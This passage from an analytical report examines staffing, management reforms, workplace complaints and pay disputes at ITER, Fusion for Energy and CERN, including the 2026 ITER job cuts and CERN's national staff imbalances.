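Bernard Bigot could not rewrite the ITER treaty, so the seven Domestic Agencies kept their own budgets, contracts and legal independence. In his action plan, he tried to make them work like departments of one project. The Council endorsed the plan on 5 March 2015, the day it appointed him, according to the ITER Organization's *Extraordinary ITER Council appoints new Director-General* (2015).

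### Bigot's plan and its results

Before 2015, a dispute between the central organization and an agency could go unresolved until the next Council meeting, perhaps six months away. Bigot created an Executive Project Board, where managers from both sides met at least once a month to settle such disputes. Below it he set up joint project teams of 20 to 50 people. He wrote in Nature that their members would be chosen according to technical need, skills and experience.

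Bigot also obtained a reserve fund, which compensated agencies when the central organization raised their costs by changing a specification. This removed one of the main obstacles in disputes like the one over bolts in the vacuum vessel. If another Member had to alter a neighbouring part, the board could discuss it within weeks and Bigot had some money to offer. He thought such a fund should equal about 20 per cent of manufacturing costs.

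The central organization caused problems for the agencies too. Fusion for Energy, the European agency, signed the contract for its vacuum vessel sectors in 2010 but received most of the designs only in mid-2012, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. The central organization also kept changing the requirements for the buildings. In June 2015 Bigot blocked any further change that affected their design. A month later 64 people from the two organizations formed a single buildings team, and by the end of November Fusion for Energy had finished the design of the main building's first three levels. The joint team for the vacuum vessel merged two rounds of review and approval into one.

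Fusion for Energy's schedule performance index, which compares completed milestones with planned ones, averaged 63 per cent in 2014 and 78 per cent in 2015. Bigot's reforms probably explain only part of the improvement. Pietro Barabaschi, who became Fusion for Energy's acting director in March 2015, introduced a separate action plan, and some of the joint teams did not start until the summer.

In December 2015 Bigot (2015) told a meeting of American fusion specialists that the Director-General now had full authority to take technical decisions. The Director-General still could not sign an agency's contracts or choose its suppliers, so the system depended on the agencies' cooperation. ITER also stopped giving each Member a deputy director-general. By 2019 it had only two deputies, according to the ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2019*.

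The Council let Bigot recruit 148 more people by the end of 2017. The staff grew from 565 in 2014 to 825 in 2017 and 929 in 2019. A personnel reform that began in 2016 introduced flexible working and a standard description of the skills ITER wanted. ITER also promoted itself as an employer in countries with few nationals on the staff. The results were mixed. Between 2018 and 2019, South Korea's share of the staff rose from 3.7 to 5.3 per cent, while India's fell from 4.2 to 3.0 per cent.

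The reforms did not produce a realistic completion date. In 2016 the Council adopted a schedule with first plasma in 2025. Independent reviewers had confirmed 2025 as the earliest technically feasible date, but the schedule left no time for setbacks, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)147* (2019) calls unusual for such a large and complicated project. ITER missed the date, partly because it had to repair some key components. It announced a new plan in June 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and research is now due to begin in 2034.

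Bigot's changes therefore seem to have made disputes between the centre and the agencies easier to settle. But a monthly board could not make up for a schedule without slack, which is also likely to be hard on the people who have to meet it.

### Complaints at Fusion for Energy

In May 2021 a Fusion for Energy staff member died by suicide. *Urgent need of Commission's increased support to Fusion for Energy* (2024), a letter from the European civil servants' union Renouveau et Démocratie, linked the death to work pressure. According to U4U, another union, a staff assembly had rejected a preliminary assessment for the inquiry, complaining that it reached no clear conclusions about the working environment. These statements do not establish why the person died.

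Three unions called a half-day strike for 24 November 2021, demanding an independent investigation and a new personnel policy (U4U, *Notice of Industrial Action*, 2021, and accompanying message). Fusion for Energy then had about 450 staff in Spain, France, Germany and Japan (Research Professional News, 2021).

The agency's own planning supports the general complaint about workload. Akingbade-Taylor (2019), in *Long Term Human Resources Plan*, a draft for the agency's governing board, counted 464 staff posts and 289 contractors. The number of posts came from a 2016 plan. The project had since become much longer and far more expensive, but the agency had received only 45 extra posts, all temporary. Contractors could fill only part of the gap, because European rules reserved certain financial and contractual tasks for staff. Even so, the draft projected a workforce 20 per cent smaller by 2027.

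The same draft counted low turnover, averaging 3.5 per cent a year, as a success for management. But low turnover at a European agency is weak evidence that staff are content, because someone who resigns from a secure, well-paid job in Barcelona may struggle to find a similar one nearby.

Members of the European Parliament took up the complaints when they examined the agency's accounts. In February 2022 the budgetary control committee received an amendment expressing concern about poor working conditions that unions and whistleblowers had exposed, according to Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work. According to Parltrack's summary of the later resolution on the 2021 accounts, the Parliament blamed the worsening environment mainly on senior management, citing opaque and dysfunctional decision-making and a lack of dialogue with staff, and called for a change in management culture.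 The resolution is better evidence than the union letters alone because the Parliament based it on internal and external assessments of management and several staff surveys.

Fusion for Energy responded with more surveys and a zero-tolerance policy on harassment. It surveyed staff engagement in October 2022, and a consultancy assessed psychosocial risks, meaning risks to mental health from the way work is organized, in June 2023. *Rapport psychosocial Fusion for Energy* (2024), by the union Renouveau et Démocratie, drew on both. In a letter of July 2025, the union wrote that trust in senior management was the lowest ever recorded in a European institution (Renouveau et Démocratie, 2025). It also quoted a new survey in which 77 per cent of staff reported exposure to interpersonal conflict, 9.9 per cent to psychological violence and 7.3 per cent to sexual harassment.

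The first percentage is hard to interpret because almost any workplace has some conflict. The harassment figure is more worrying, although the letter gives the union's interpretation of the survey. By March 2026 the European Commission had sent its chief confidential counsellor to help staff at the agency in person, but Renouveau et Démocratie (2026) still described a crisis that had lasted far too long.

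### Complaints at ITER itself

The accusations against the central organization came mainly from Claessens, ITER's head of communication from April 2011 to March 2015 (*When selling science misleads public*, Public Understanding of Science, 2025). His 2021 report, *ITER*, addressed to the ITER Council, the European Parliament and others, alleged that ITER was silencing or dismissing employees who spoke openly about problems with the reactor. Claessens left the month Bigot arrived, so his account of the later years relies on public information and conversations with staff, including several heads of department.

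ITER's turnover rose from 3.8 per cent in 2020 to 7.0 per cent in 2022, then fell to 4.6 per cent in 2023. These figures are consistent with some discontent, but the pandemic had made moving difficult, and some of the people who left in 2022 had probably postponed their departure. Turnover also cannot show whether managers punished critics, because a few dismissals could frighten hundreds of people into silence without visibly changing the annual rate.

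In its account of 2021, the ITER Organization said that working from home up to three days a week was giving good results, and its new head of human resources promised to support staff well-being. This does little to address an accusation of retaliation. ITER later adopted a two-year plan to prevent psychosocial risks, which suggests that its managers accepted that stress was a problem.

The evidence of bad management is much stronger for Fusion for Energy than for the ITER Organization. The Parliament, the unions and the agency's own surveys largely agree about Fusion for Energy, whereas the case against ITER rests on one critic and the people he spoke to. Both bodies had trouble while the joint teams were supposed to be bringing their staff closer together.

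### Barabaschi's changes

Bigot died in May 2022, and the Council unanimously chose Barabaschi to succeed him. Barabaschi had started his career at JET and led design integration for ITER in Germany before joining Fusion for Energy, according to IFPiLM's *ITER appoints new Director-General*. He took office in October. His first staffing priorities included keeping and motivating good people, recruiting more widely and working more closely with the agencies, according to the ITER Organization's *2022 ITER Report on Human Resources*.

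In 2023 ITER simplified its job requirements and began to advertise individual posts at more than one grade. QST's list of vacancies for 2025–26, *Positions of Professional and Support Staff of ITER Organization*, shows that a project control expert, for example, can enter at either of the two lowest professional grades. An engineer with only a few years' experience can apply without meeting the requirements for the higher grade.

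On 1 January 2025 ITER adopted a matrix organization, in which engineers belong to a technical unit but work on projects led by someone else. Managers can then move them as the work changes. Fusion for Energy had made a similar change in 2019, when it reduced each programme team to a core of seven to eleven staff and lent out other engineers from a central unit. It hoped to stop teams from keeping people they no longer needed. The drawback is that an engineer has two bosses, who may want different things.

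ITER also expanded its rewards for good work, and in 2025 it improved benefits for expatriates and parents. These benefits may matter more than they sound, because 78 per cent of the staff had at least one dependent child at the end of that year. A job at ITER therefore usually means moving a family to Provence, which is a longer move for an Indian or American family than for a French or Italian one.

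ITER hired more widely after these changes. Between late 2022 and late 2025, people from outside the European Union rose from 30 to 37 per cent of applicants and from 42 to 69 per cent of newcomers. The share of women among newcomers rose from 14 to 26 per cent. The ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2025*, which gives these figures, credits the increases to Barabaschi's reforms. That is plausible, but ITER made several changes at once, so nobody can tell which of them worked.

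Applications also recovered.

| Year | Applications | Newcomers | Applications per newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4,012 | 118 | 34 |
| 2020 | 3,488 | 91 | 38 |
| 2023 | 1,689 | 87 | 19 |
| 2024 | 1,850 | 45 | 41 |
| 2025 | 3,386 | 58 | 58 |

Applications rose sharply, from 1,850 in 2024 to 3,386 in 2025, but simpler requirements encourage weak candidates to apply as well as strong ones. The 2025 total was still lower than in 2019, but ITER hired twice as many people that year, and more vacancies attract more applicants.

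Under the new schedule, recruitment can change the workforce only slowly. The Council has capped the staff at 1,170. Staff numbers fell for the first time in ITER's history in 2024, from 1,102 to 1,092, and managers expected them to stay roughly stable, according to the ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2024*. At about 60 departures a year, replacing half the staff would take a decade, even if none of the new hires left.

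Assembly has gone well under the 2024 plan. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that in July 2026 ITER installed the sixth of the nine large sector modules that form the machine's ring-shaped core, almost six months ahead of schedule. Being early is easier against a two-year-old schedule than against the original one, which set first plasma for 2018, but the staff can evidently assemble the machine.

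### The workforce at the end of 2025

On 31 December 2025 ITER had 1,092 staff. Sixty people had left during the year, a turnover of 5.5 per cent. Only 20 per cent of the staff had a PhD, almost the same share as in 2019, and another 57 per cent had a master's or engineering degree. The low share of PhDs is to be expected, because ITER is still building its machine and has not yet done any research with it. Its recruitment so far shows whether a treaty organization can hire engineers, but it will not be clear until the 2030s whether ITER can also attract leading plasma physicists.

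The staff are getting older. The average age was 44.2 in 2019 and 47.7 at the end of 2025, and an employee of average age will be about 56 when research begins. Only two people were in their twenties. In 2019 about a third of the staff were under 40, but by 2025 just 16 per cent were. (The average rose by 1.4 years in 2025 alone. A workforce that nobody joined or left would age by exactly one year, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 may not be fully comparable.)

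Wider grade ranges were meant to bring in people early in their careers, but ITER hires too few people for this to have much effect, and it loses younger staff quickly. Seventeen people in their thirties left in 2025, and 176 remained at the end of the year. By ITER's method of counting, that is turnover of nearly 10 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for people in their forties.

The table below shows the number of staff from each Member and the Member's personnel return, which is its share of staff divided by its share of construction costs (5/11 for Europe and 1/11 for each of the others). India, for example, has 19 of the 1,092 staff, or 1.7 per cent, and a 9.1 per cent share of construction costs, so its return is 0.2.

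| Member | Staff | Share of staff | Personnel return | Turnover in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 684 | 62.6% | 1.4 | 5.1% |
| Russia | 103 | 9.4% | 1.0 | 1.9% |
| China | 100 | 9.2% | 1.0 | 3.0% |
| South Korea | 73 | 6.7% | 0.7 | 5.5% |
| Japan | 58 | 5.3% | 0.6 | 8.6% |
| United States | 42 | 3.8% | 0.4 | 9.5% |
| India | 19 | 1.7% | 0.2 | 31.6% |

(Another 13 people came from Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.)

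Euratom promised to accept extra Japanese staff as part of the bargain over ITER's site. Twenty years later, Japan has only about half the staff that its contribution alone would justify. Being allowed to exceed its quota has evidently not helped Japan much, because it cannot find enough people who want to go.

Russia's share of the staff has nearly doubled from 5.1 per cent in 2019, and Russians are the least likely to leave. After the invasion of Ukraine they presumably had fewer attractive alternatives at home or elsewhere in Europe. American engineers have more attractive alternatives. A U4U letter of December 2025 mentioned the rapid rise of private American fusion companies, which must compete with ITER for some of the same people.

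The turnover rates for the smaller groups are unreliable. The American rate represents four departures, and a fifth would have raised it to about 12 per cent. India's 31.6 per cent is six departures divided by the 19 people who remained. Divided by the roughly 25 people there at the start of the year, it would be 24 per cent. But India's rate was already 22 per cent in 2024, and ITER hired no new Indian staff in 2025, so the decline in Indian staff is more than a one-year fluctuation.

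In practice, ITER already favours applicants from outside Europe. In 2025 it hired 18 of 2,147 European applicants (0.8 per cent) and 40 of 1,239 applicants from the other Members (3.2 per cent). There was also a gap in 2019, when the success rate was 2.2 per cent for Europeans and 13.9 per cent for South Koreans. Some of the gap probably reflects a wish to balance nationalities. But ITER calls these "nominated" applications, so governments may also screen candidates before ITER sees them. Applicants willing to move from Seoul to Provence may also be more serious than those applying from Marseille.

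Such preferences cannot help much when few people from a country apply. In 2019 only 20 of ITER's 4,012 applications came from India, and ITER hired none of those applicants.

### Why India sends Project Associates

India has 19 employees at ITER but many more people there as Project Associates, who are on loan from their home institutes. At the end of 2025 ITER had 219 Project Associates, of whom 152 came from India, 25 from Europe, 16 from Russia, 15 from China, 6 from South Korea, 5 from Japan and none from the United States.

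The workforce including Associates is 1,311 people, 171 of them Indian. Counting the Associates raises India's share from 1.7 to 13 per cent and its personnel return from 0.2 to 1.4, the highest of any Member. Europe's return falls to 1.2. India therefore has too few people at ITER if one counts only those on ITER's payroll, but more than its share if one also counts the Associates.

The treaty's negotiators expected secondment to supply about half the staff, but it has almost disappeared, with 15 staff on secondment in 2019 and five in 2025. Project Associates have taken over much of that role. Their number rose from 64 in 2018 to 160 in 2019 and 209 in 2020, when 55.5 per cent were already Indian, according to the ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2020*.

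ITER recruits Associates by publishing descriptions of the work it needs, and home institutes propose people to do it. In 2025 it published 52 of these calls and received 245 applications. Associates can stay for up to six years.

India most likely prefers Associates because it wants its engineers back. It joined ITER partly to learn how to build a fusion machine, and an engineer who takes a staff post in France may never return. An Associate still has an Indian employer and has to leave ITER within six years. The institute can also choose who goes, which matters if it wants experience in a particular system. Having a job at home also makes the move less risky for the engineers, as the return tickets did at JET.

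Associates give ITER more people than it could employ as staff. The Council's cap of 1,170 applies to staff but not to Associates. At the end of 2025, ITER could have added only 78 employees before reaching the cap, and it had almost three times that many Associates. About four-fifths of the Associates work in the construction department, which should need fewer people once the machine is complete, and ITER will not have to dismiss them when their agreements end.

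The arrangement has drawbacks for both sides. ITER loses each Associate's experience after six years, and research is at least eight years away. India has many people on the construction site but few in permanent posts, and presumably few among the managers who make decisions. India may also have fewer candidates for staff posts because some of the Indian engineers best suited to ITER are already there as Associates.

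Unequal pay could also cause trouble, as it did at JET, if an Indian Associate earns much less than an ITER employee doing similar work in the same team.

The absence of American Associates suggests that the system suits some countries much better than others. A home institute must be able to spare good engineers for several years and expect to benefit when they return. India's public fusion programme can use returning engineers, but an American laboratory may worry that its engineers will leave for a private company.

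### The staff cuts of 2026

The figures for the end of 2025 are already out of date, because ITER ran short of money. Several Members were expected to pay less cash than planned between 2026 and 2028. Only about a tenth of the resources for building ITER come in cash, and that cash has to cover the central staff's salaries.

The Council met on 25 and 26 June 2026. Its public statement, the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), praised the project's progress and did not mention job cuts. According to U4U's *What are the consequences of staff cuts decided by the ITER Organisation* (2026), a letter from three unions of European officials, the Council had also told Barabaschi to abolish posts without delay. On 1 July he told staff to expect a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of ITER's income, and the loss of 6 to 8 per cent of staff positions, or 66 to 87 people,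 which would leave a little over 1,000.

ITER first invited volunteers to leave, but gave them only until 10 July to apply. On 22 July it sent letters to the people whose posts it intended to abolish. They had five working days to respond, and the unions say the letters did not identify the posts. ITER confirmed the decisions on 31 July, and the contracts ended on 30 November.

The Council had changed the staff rules just before this. According to the unions, the notice period fell from six months to four and the maximum compensation from twelve months' pay to eight. (Elsewhere in the same letter, they say notice fell from nine months to three, but four months fits the dates.) Someone with at least 12 years' service lost a third of the combined value of notice and compensation. ITER applied the new terms to existing contracts.

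The unions, which represent staff at the Commission and Fusion for Energy, wrote their letter to oppose the cuts. ITER has objected that they have no standing to intervene. According to the letter, Barabaschi told staff that the aim was to keep the project going and to be able to restart postponed work quickly when money returned. ITER also told the people affected that it had looked for other posts for them and found none. If those people challenge the decisions, the ILO's tribunal may have to decide whether the procedure was lawful.

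ITER's total labour costs in 2025 were €191 million, so cutting them by 6 to 8 per cent would save roughly €11 million to €15 million a year, less than a tenth of the €170 million shortfall. ITER also plans to postpone about €200 million of other spending up to the end of 2028. The unions argue that ITER can resume the postponed work later but cannot easily recover the knowledge of the people it dismissed, some of whom left without handing over to a successor. That seems right for specialists with long experience of a particular system, who are hard to replace in any case.

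The cuts may also make recruitment harder. Some of the people who lost their jobs had signed or renewed contracts in the second half of 2025 that were supposed to run until 2030.

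## CERN's pay and contracts since 2010

ITER cut posts in 2026 because several Members were paying less than planned. CERN's income has been steadier, but it has a long-running dispute with its staff over pay. In three successive reviews since 2010, salary surveys found that CERN paid less than Swiss industry, and each time the Council left the gap largely unchanged. The CERN Staff Association argues that this is making the laboratory less attractive to work for. Management has replied that people turn down jobs at CERN for other reasons.

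### How CERN sets pay

CERN's five-yearly review must cover staff salaries, graduates' stipends and visiting scientists' subsistence allowances, and it may also cover other conditions, such as pensions or contract policy. CERN compares its three lowest grades with local employers and the rest with employers in the best-paying member states, under the Noblemaire principle. In 2021 the OECD ranked Switzerland first for pay and Germany second. CERN's engineers can therefore compare their salaries with those at Swiss high-tech companies, a demanding standard.

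Management and the Staff Association first try to agree on proposals, and if they fail, the Director-General arbitrates. This favours management, because the Director-General heads it. The proposals then go to the Tripartite Employment Conditions Forum (TREF), where delegates from the member states discuss them with both sides. TREF passes its views to the Finance Committee, which makes a recommendation to the Council. According to the CERN Staff Association's *CERN's Five-Yearly Review*, the process typically takes at least two years, and objections from member states or a staff referendum can send the proposals back to the beginning.

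Salaries also rise a little each year under a separate formula based on the cost of living in Geneva and changes in the real pay of civil servants in Switzerland and the larger contributing states. The provisional increase for 2026 was 1 per cent. These annual increases protect staff against inflation but do not bring their pay closer to private-sector salaries.

### What the salary surveys found

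The figures below come from Evrard's seminar for the Staff Association. CERN staff pay no national income tax, so the OECD deducts tax from company salaries before comparing them with CERN's. A gap of 41 per cent means Swiss high-tech companies paid CHF 141 after tax for every CHF 100 that CERN paid.

| Review | Average gap with Swiss high-tech companies | Decision on staff salaries |
|---|---|---|
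| 2010 | 41% | Rises of 0, 2 or 4%, depending on career path, to cover higher health insurance contributions |
| 2015 | 31% | No general rise, but a new salary structure |
| 2021 | 9% | No change |

The measured gap fell from 31 to 9 per cent, although CERN had given no general pay rise in between. The CERN Staff Association's *Focus on TREF's Meeting of 28 May 2021* attributed the fall to two changes in the OECD's method. In 2010 and 2015 the OECD had deducted Zurich taxes from the Swiss salaries, but in 2021 it deducted Geneva taxes, which are higher. This narrowed the gap by about six percentage points. For more than a third of the jobs, the OECD also used CERN salaries that were 14 to 15 per cent higher than in 2015. CERN had raised the maximum salary for those jobs, but only some employees could ever reach it, usually late in their careers.

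If both criticisms are right, the two changes explain roughly half of the 22-point fall, and the gap under the old method would have been about 20 per cent. This is only a rough estimate. (The Staff Association called six points a large fraction of the 2015 gap, which is an odd description if that gap was 31 points, so its figures may not all cover the same jobs.)

Comparing CERN with a company in Geneva or Zurich is best done using the taxes of the company's city, but switching from one city's taxes to the other's makes it hard to tell whether CERN's position has improved. The OECD attributed the improvement mainly to changes in the relative cost of living in Germany and Switzerland. As the Staff Association pointed out, that cannot explain why the gap with Swiss companies narrowed, since they pay in the same currency and country as CERN.

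The Staff Association refused for the first time to accept the results. It called the 9 per cent gap artificial but still asked for a rise of that size. Management answered that the data did not support a rise, and the Director-General agreed. CERN's *The 2021 five-yearly review completes its course*, written by the personnel department, said that the laboratory could still attract and keep people from all its member states, though it had persistent difficulty with some. The department attributed the difficulty to family circumstances, partners' careers and contract policy, among other things, but not to salaries. The Council approved the decision unanimously in December 2021.

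The member states had a reason to agree, since they would have had to pay for a rise. In CERN's 2025 accounts, staff cost roughly CHF 610 million, excluding internal tax. A 9 per cent rise would cost about CHF 55 million a year, or nearly 4 per cent of CERN's income. CERN was already paying CHF 60 million a year to repair its pension fund.

Three employees appealed in April 2022 against the decision not to raise salaries, according to CERN's *2022 annual report* on disputes, and one later withdrew. The other two went to the ILO's tribunal, where staff had also challenged the 2005 and 2015 reviews. In CERN's *2024 Annual Report* on disputes, the personnel department expected a ruling in 2026.

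### The career reform of 2016

The 2015 review changed how staff pay grows over a career. CERN abolished fixed pay steps and sorted jobs into ten grades. Under the new system, called MERIT, an employee's annual rise is a percentage of the midpoint of the salary range for their job, and that percentage depends on their performance rating. A promotion no longer brings an immediate rise. Good performers can also receive one-off payments of 1.15 or 2.15 per cent, but these do not count towards their pensions.

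CERN also cut the promotion budget from 2.1 to about 1.4 per cent of total salaries. Evrard estimates that the new system of advancement and promotion had saved CHF 60 million by 2025.

If someone's salary grows half a percentage point more slowly each year, after 20 years it will be almost 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The OECD comparison did not capture this effect. It made CERN look more generous, because the same reform raised the maximum salaries for some jobs. This may be the Staff Association's best argument against the figure of 9 per cent.

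The slower progression probably discourages existing staff more than applicants, who know their starting salary but not how quickly they will advance. But newcomers get less generous pensions, and those who joined after 2012 have a normal retirement age of 67.

### Lower stipends for graduates

In 2022 CERN started a Graduate Programme that replaced most of its fellowships. Evrard says the change cut stipends by about 10 per cent. The Staff Association says the cut particularly affected graduates at the start of their careers. During the 2021 review, CERN had said that the new programme would offer competitive conditions, and its surveys had found the old stipends attractive. Management may have concluded that it could pay less and still fill the places.

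If so, it was right about the number of applicants. In 2025 more than 18,000 people applied to the programme and 482 joined. It is harder to say whether the best candidates still come.

Graduates have become a larger part of the workforce. The number of fellows and graduates rose by 23 per cent between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while staff numbers grew by 2 per cent. In a 2026 survey, half of the graduates who replied thought they were doing work that belonged to staff members. The growth in numbers is consistent with that complaint, though it could also mean that CERN is training more people. Since 2023 CERN has recorded the cost of graduates under materials rather than personnel, so a department that takes on a graduate instead of a staff member reports lower personnel spending.

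### From a limited-duration to an indefinite contract

Graduates who want to stay at CERN have to compete for a staff post like anyone else, and most staff posts are also temporary at first. Under the policy CERN adopted in March 2015, the first contract lasts up to five years and can be extended by up to three more (Lahaye and Evrard, *Politique des contrats au CERN*, written for the Staff Association, 2021). Some first contracts are much shorter, such as the two-year contract offered in CERN's job advertisement *Open Science & EU Project Support Officer* (2025).

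To stay longer, an employee has to win an indefinite post in an annual internal competition. CERN's *Information session for candidates* (2024) set out that year's procedure:

1. Department heads proposed posts, and the Director-General decided which to open. CERN advertised them on 1 August.
2. Staff on limited-duration contracts had until 30 August to apply. They needed to have passed probation and to be nationals of a full member state, so citizens of associate members such as India could not apply.
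3. Shortlisted candidates supplied two references and their last three performance reports.
4. Between mid-September and December, a review board interviewed each of them for 45 minutes, in English and French. It considered their long-term potential as well as their skills.
5. The board made a recommendation, and the Director-General took the decision.

This gives CERN several years to observe someone before committing for decades, which is sensible given that hardly anyone left in the 1980s. But even an excellent engineer may have nothing to apply for if a department does not open a suitable post.

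In its guide for candidates, CERN warned that posts were limited but gave no success rate. Lahaye and Evrard wrote that a rate below 50 per cent would be unacceptable. If CERN keeps the number of permanent staff constant, it can award an indefinite contract each time a permanent employee leaves. The Staff Association expects more than 600 departures over ten years, or about 60 a year, presumably mostly retirements. CERN advertised about 140 staff vacancies a year between 2019 and 2024, so a rough guess is that about four in ten recruits would eventually get a permanent post. Resignations by permanent staff would improve the odds, and the larger intake of 2025 will make them worse.

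Staff whom CERN refuses an indefinite contract have little prospect of reversing the decision. One former employee complained to the ILO's tribunal in April 2020, and the judges dismissed the case more than four years later.

The uncertainty is a particular problem for people with established careers. When CERN's personnel department surveyed nationals of under-represented countries, one comment was that people over 35 have to ask themselves whether a temporary post is still worth applying for. For example, a 38-year-old with a permanent job in Munich could move a family to Geneva and be looking for work again at 46. EMBL's staff also face having to leave, but they all know from the start when that will probably be.

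### How long hiring takes

Recruiting a staff member takes six months on average, according to the CERN Staff Association's article *Let's Anticipate Recruitment*. Graduates can arrive sooner. CERN began to recruit some of them continuously in 2023, instead of on fixed selection dates, and its personnel department allowed at least two months in its *Graduate Selection Process Update* (2023). Rules to widen the range of candidates may add to the delay. James Purvis's *The shift to Conscious hiring at CERN* (2024) lists a slower process and the loss of good candidates among the risks.

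Six months is a long time for an applicant who has another offer, and CERN also loses expertise if a specialist retires before a successor arrives. In the 2026 survey, 86 per cent of staff wanted the laboratory to open posts earlier so that people could hand over their work. CERN needed many of its most experienced people to upgrade the collider during the long shutdown that began in the summer of 2026. Before the shutdown, the Staff Association reported that member states had asked why part of the budget had gone unspent, and that management had blamed a shortage of available staff for delays to projects that were ready to start.

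CERN's accounts for 2025 only partly support this. Management mentioned recruitment delays on the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the LHC, but attributed most of that year's underspending to late equipment, contracts and building work. CERN budgeted for about 2,704 full-time staff across its programmes and employed 2,681, a shortfall of less than 1 per cent, far smaller than JET's in the 1980s. CERN evidently fills its posts eventually, though some teams have to wait.

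### How serious is the recruitment problem?

The CERN Staff Association's *CERN Five-Yearly Review Survey* (2026) is the broadest recent evidence of discontent. A team from the University of Geneva was to carry it out, and 64 per cent of staff replied. Of those, 74.3 per cent believed that CERN had difficulty attracting highly skilled people from all member states. Even if everyone who did not reply disagreed, that would be nearly half the staff.

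But these are the opinions of people who accepted a job at CERN, and few of them can know why others did not. Someone who thinks CERN gets excellent Italians and too few Germans would have to agree with the statement, so the result does not show that three-quarters of the staff think the quality of their colleagues is falling.

The graduates' answers are more telling because they concern their own situation. In the CERN Staff Association's *CERN Five-Yearly Review Survey* article on graduates, 82 per cent said that the contract policy made CERN less attractive, and only 38 per cent considered their stipend attractive. About 70 per cent reported significant stress because they would not qualify for unemployment benefits when their contracts ended. Fewer than half of all graduates took part, and unhappy ones may have been more likely to reply. Still, nearly half of the respondents were satisfied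 with their professional experience overall, so the responses were not uniformly negative.

The Staff Association commissioned the survey to help it negotiate, so it has an interest in finding problems. It also wrongly reported at first that 19 per cent of users could not cover their basic needs. It later explained in its *News* that 4.7 per cent could not, and that another 14.5 per cent had barely enough.

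Some of its other findings are more persuasive because they do not help its case for higher pay. More than 80 per cent of staff named autonomy, meaningful work and collaboration as important reasons for their commitment, and about 80 per cent enjoyed their work. Evrard (2025), in *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN*, also acknowledged that retention was "not problematic", with resignations below 2 per cent a year. However, resignations had been rising, and the rate was under 0.4 per cent in the five years to 1985. Neither figure includes people whose contracts expired.

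Management has an interest in showing that current salaries are high enough, and it relies mainly on application figures to do so. In 2025 CERN interviewed 720 people for staff posts, only about three for each person it hired, so there are probably far fewer serious candidates than applications. Three interviewees per hire still gives a selection board some choice.

Respondents to the survey of nationals from under-represented countries listed salary both among CERN's attractions and among the things it should improve, so the survey does not settle the argument about pay. Some engineers and technicians also complained that CERN's technology was no longer at the cutting edge, which is worrying for a laboratory whose machines have always attracted people.

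Management and staff disagree about salaries but agree that contract policy puts people off. The personnel department said so in 2021, while defending the decision not to raise pay, and the graduates said the same five years later. CERN was also able to recruit when the measured pay gap was 41 per cent. Average pay is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, although it may well be decisive for an engineer who already earns a good salary in Zurich or Munich. Offering more people permanent posts, or telling them sooner whether they can expect one, would probably help recruitment more than a small general pay rise. But more permanent posts would leave fewer vacancies for newcomers, which is the problem that limited-duration contracts were meant to solve.

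### The 2027 review

CERN will now have to consider pay and contracts together. Management's plan for the next five-yearly review, described in *Report by the Chair of TREF, Sarah Verth, to the Finance Committee* (Verth, 2026), covers expatriation and family benefits, contract policy, career structure and performance management, as well as salaries, stipends and allowances. Contract policy was last on the agenda in 2005, according to Evrard's list of past reviews. TREF supported the plan in May 2026, and at its June session the Council approved the list of conditions to review (CERN Council, *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council*, 2026).

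The Council has changed one of the family conditions that management blamed in 2021. From July 2026 CERN offers longer maternity and parental leave, and it extends limited-duration contracts by six months for staff who take maternity leave. In a second report to the Finance Committee, Verth welcomed the changes but noted that some member states and other international organizations still offer more.

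The Staff Association discussed the review at public meetings in October 2026, but the news it published up to mid-November contained no new salary comparison. The Council settled the last review in December of that review's second year. If the current review followed the same timetable, the Council would decide on salaries in December 2027.

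## National shares of CERN's staff, and what quotas do to quality

According to CERN's *TREF reference documents*, its five-yearly reviews are meant to ensure that employment conditions attract and keep highly competent staff from all member states. CERN recruits many people from some member states and very few from others. Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden pay almost half of the budget, but their nationals hold only about 17 per cent of staff posts. Since 2024 CERN has tried to correct this by changing how it selects candidates.

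CERN's staff rule S II 1.03, which Evrard quotes, requires the Director-General to appoint people of the highest competence and integrity. Rule S II 1.04 covers the fair distribution of nationalities and the balance of men and women, but it is expressly subject to rule S II 1.03.

Competence therefore comes before nationality if the two conflict. How often they conflict depends on what "highest competence" means. If it means the best applicant for each post, nationality can only break ties. If it means anyone above a high standard, a selection board can use nationality to choose among the suitable applicants. Boards cannot measure competence exactly, so in practice they probably have more freedom than the stricter reading allows.

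### Returns by country

A country's personnel return is its share of the staff divided by its share of the budget. The returns below come from Evrard, and the budget shares come from CERN's *Personnel Statistics 2019* (2020).

| Country | Share of budget, 2019 | Return, 2020 | Return, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 13.7% | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| Greece | 1.1% | 1.92 | 2.61 |
| Portugal | 1.1% | 1.93 | 2.25 |
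| Switzerland | 4.0% | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| Italy | 10.1% | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| Spain | 6.9% | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Austria | 2.1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Britain | 15.7% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Netherlands | 4.4% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Sweden | 2.6% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Denmark | 1.8% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Germany | 20.2% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Norway | 2.4% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In 2024, 13 countries had returns below 0.5. A small contributor's return can change a lot when one person arrives or leaves, which is probably why Estonia's went from 0 to 0.27 that year. Measured in posts, the gaps for Germany and Britain are much larger, at roughly 350 and 200.

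According to Evrard, the Staff Association warned in 2020 that the imbalance had continued to grow over the previous 20 years.

French nationals hold about 37 per cent of the posts. Germany's share can rise only if other countries' shares fall. To bring France's return down to 1, CERN would have to give about 600 posts now held by French nationals to people of other nationalities. Many of these posts would be hard to fill from abroad. In 2019, 45 per cent of the staff did technical, manual or office work, and many people suited to such jobs live near the laboratory.

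### Why so few Germans work at CERN

In 2019, 14,046 people applied for staff posts and CERN selected 116 of them. One can split a country's return among these recruits into the number of its nationals who apply and their success once they do:

return among recruits = (share of applicants ÷ share of budget) × (country's success rate ÷ average success rate)

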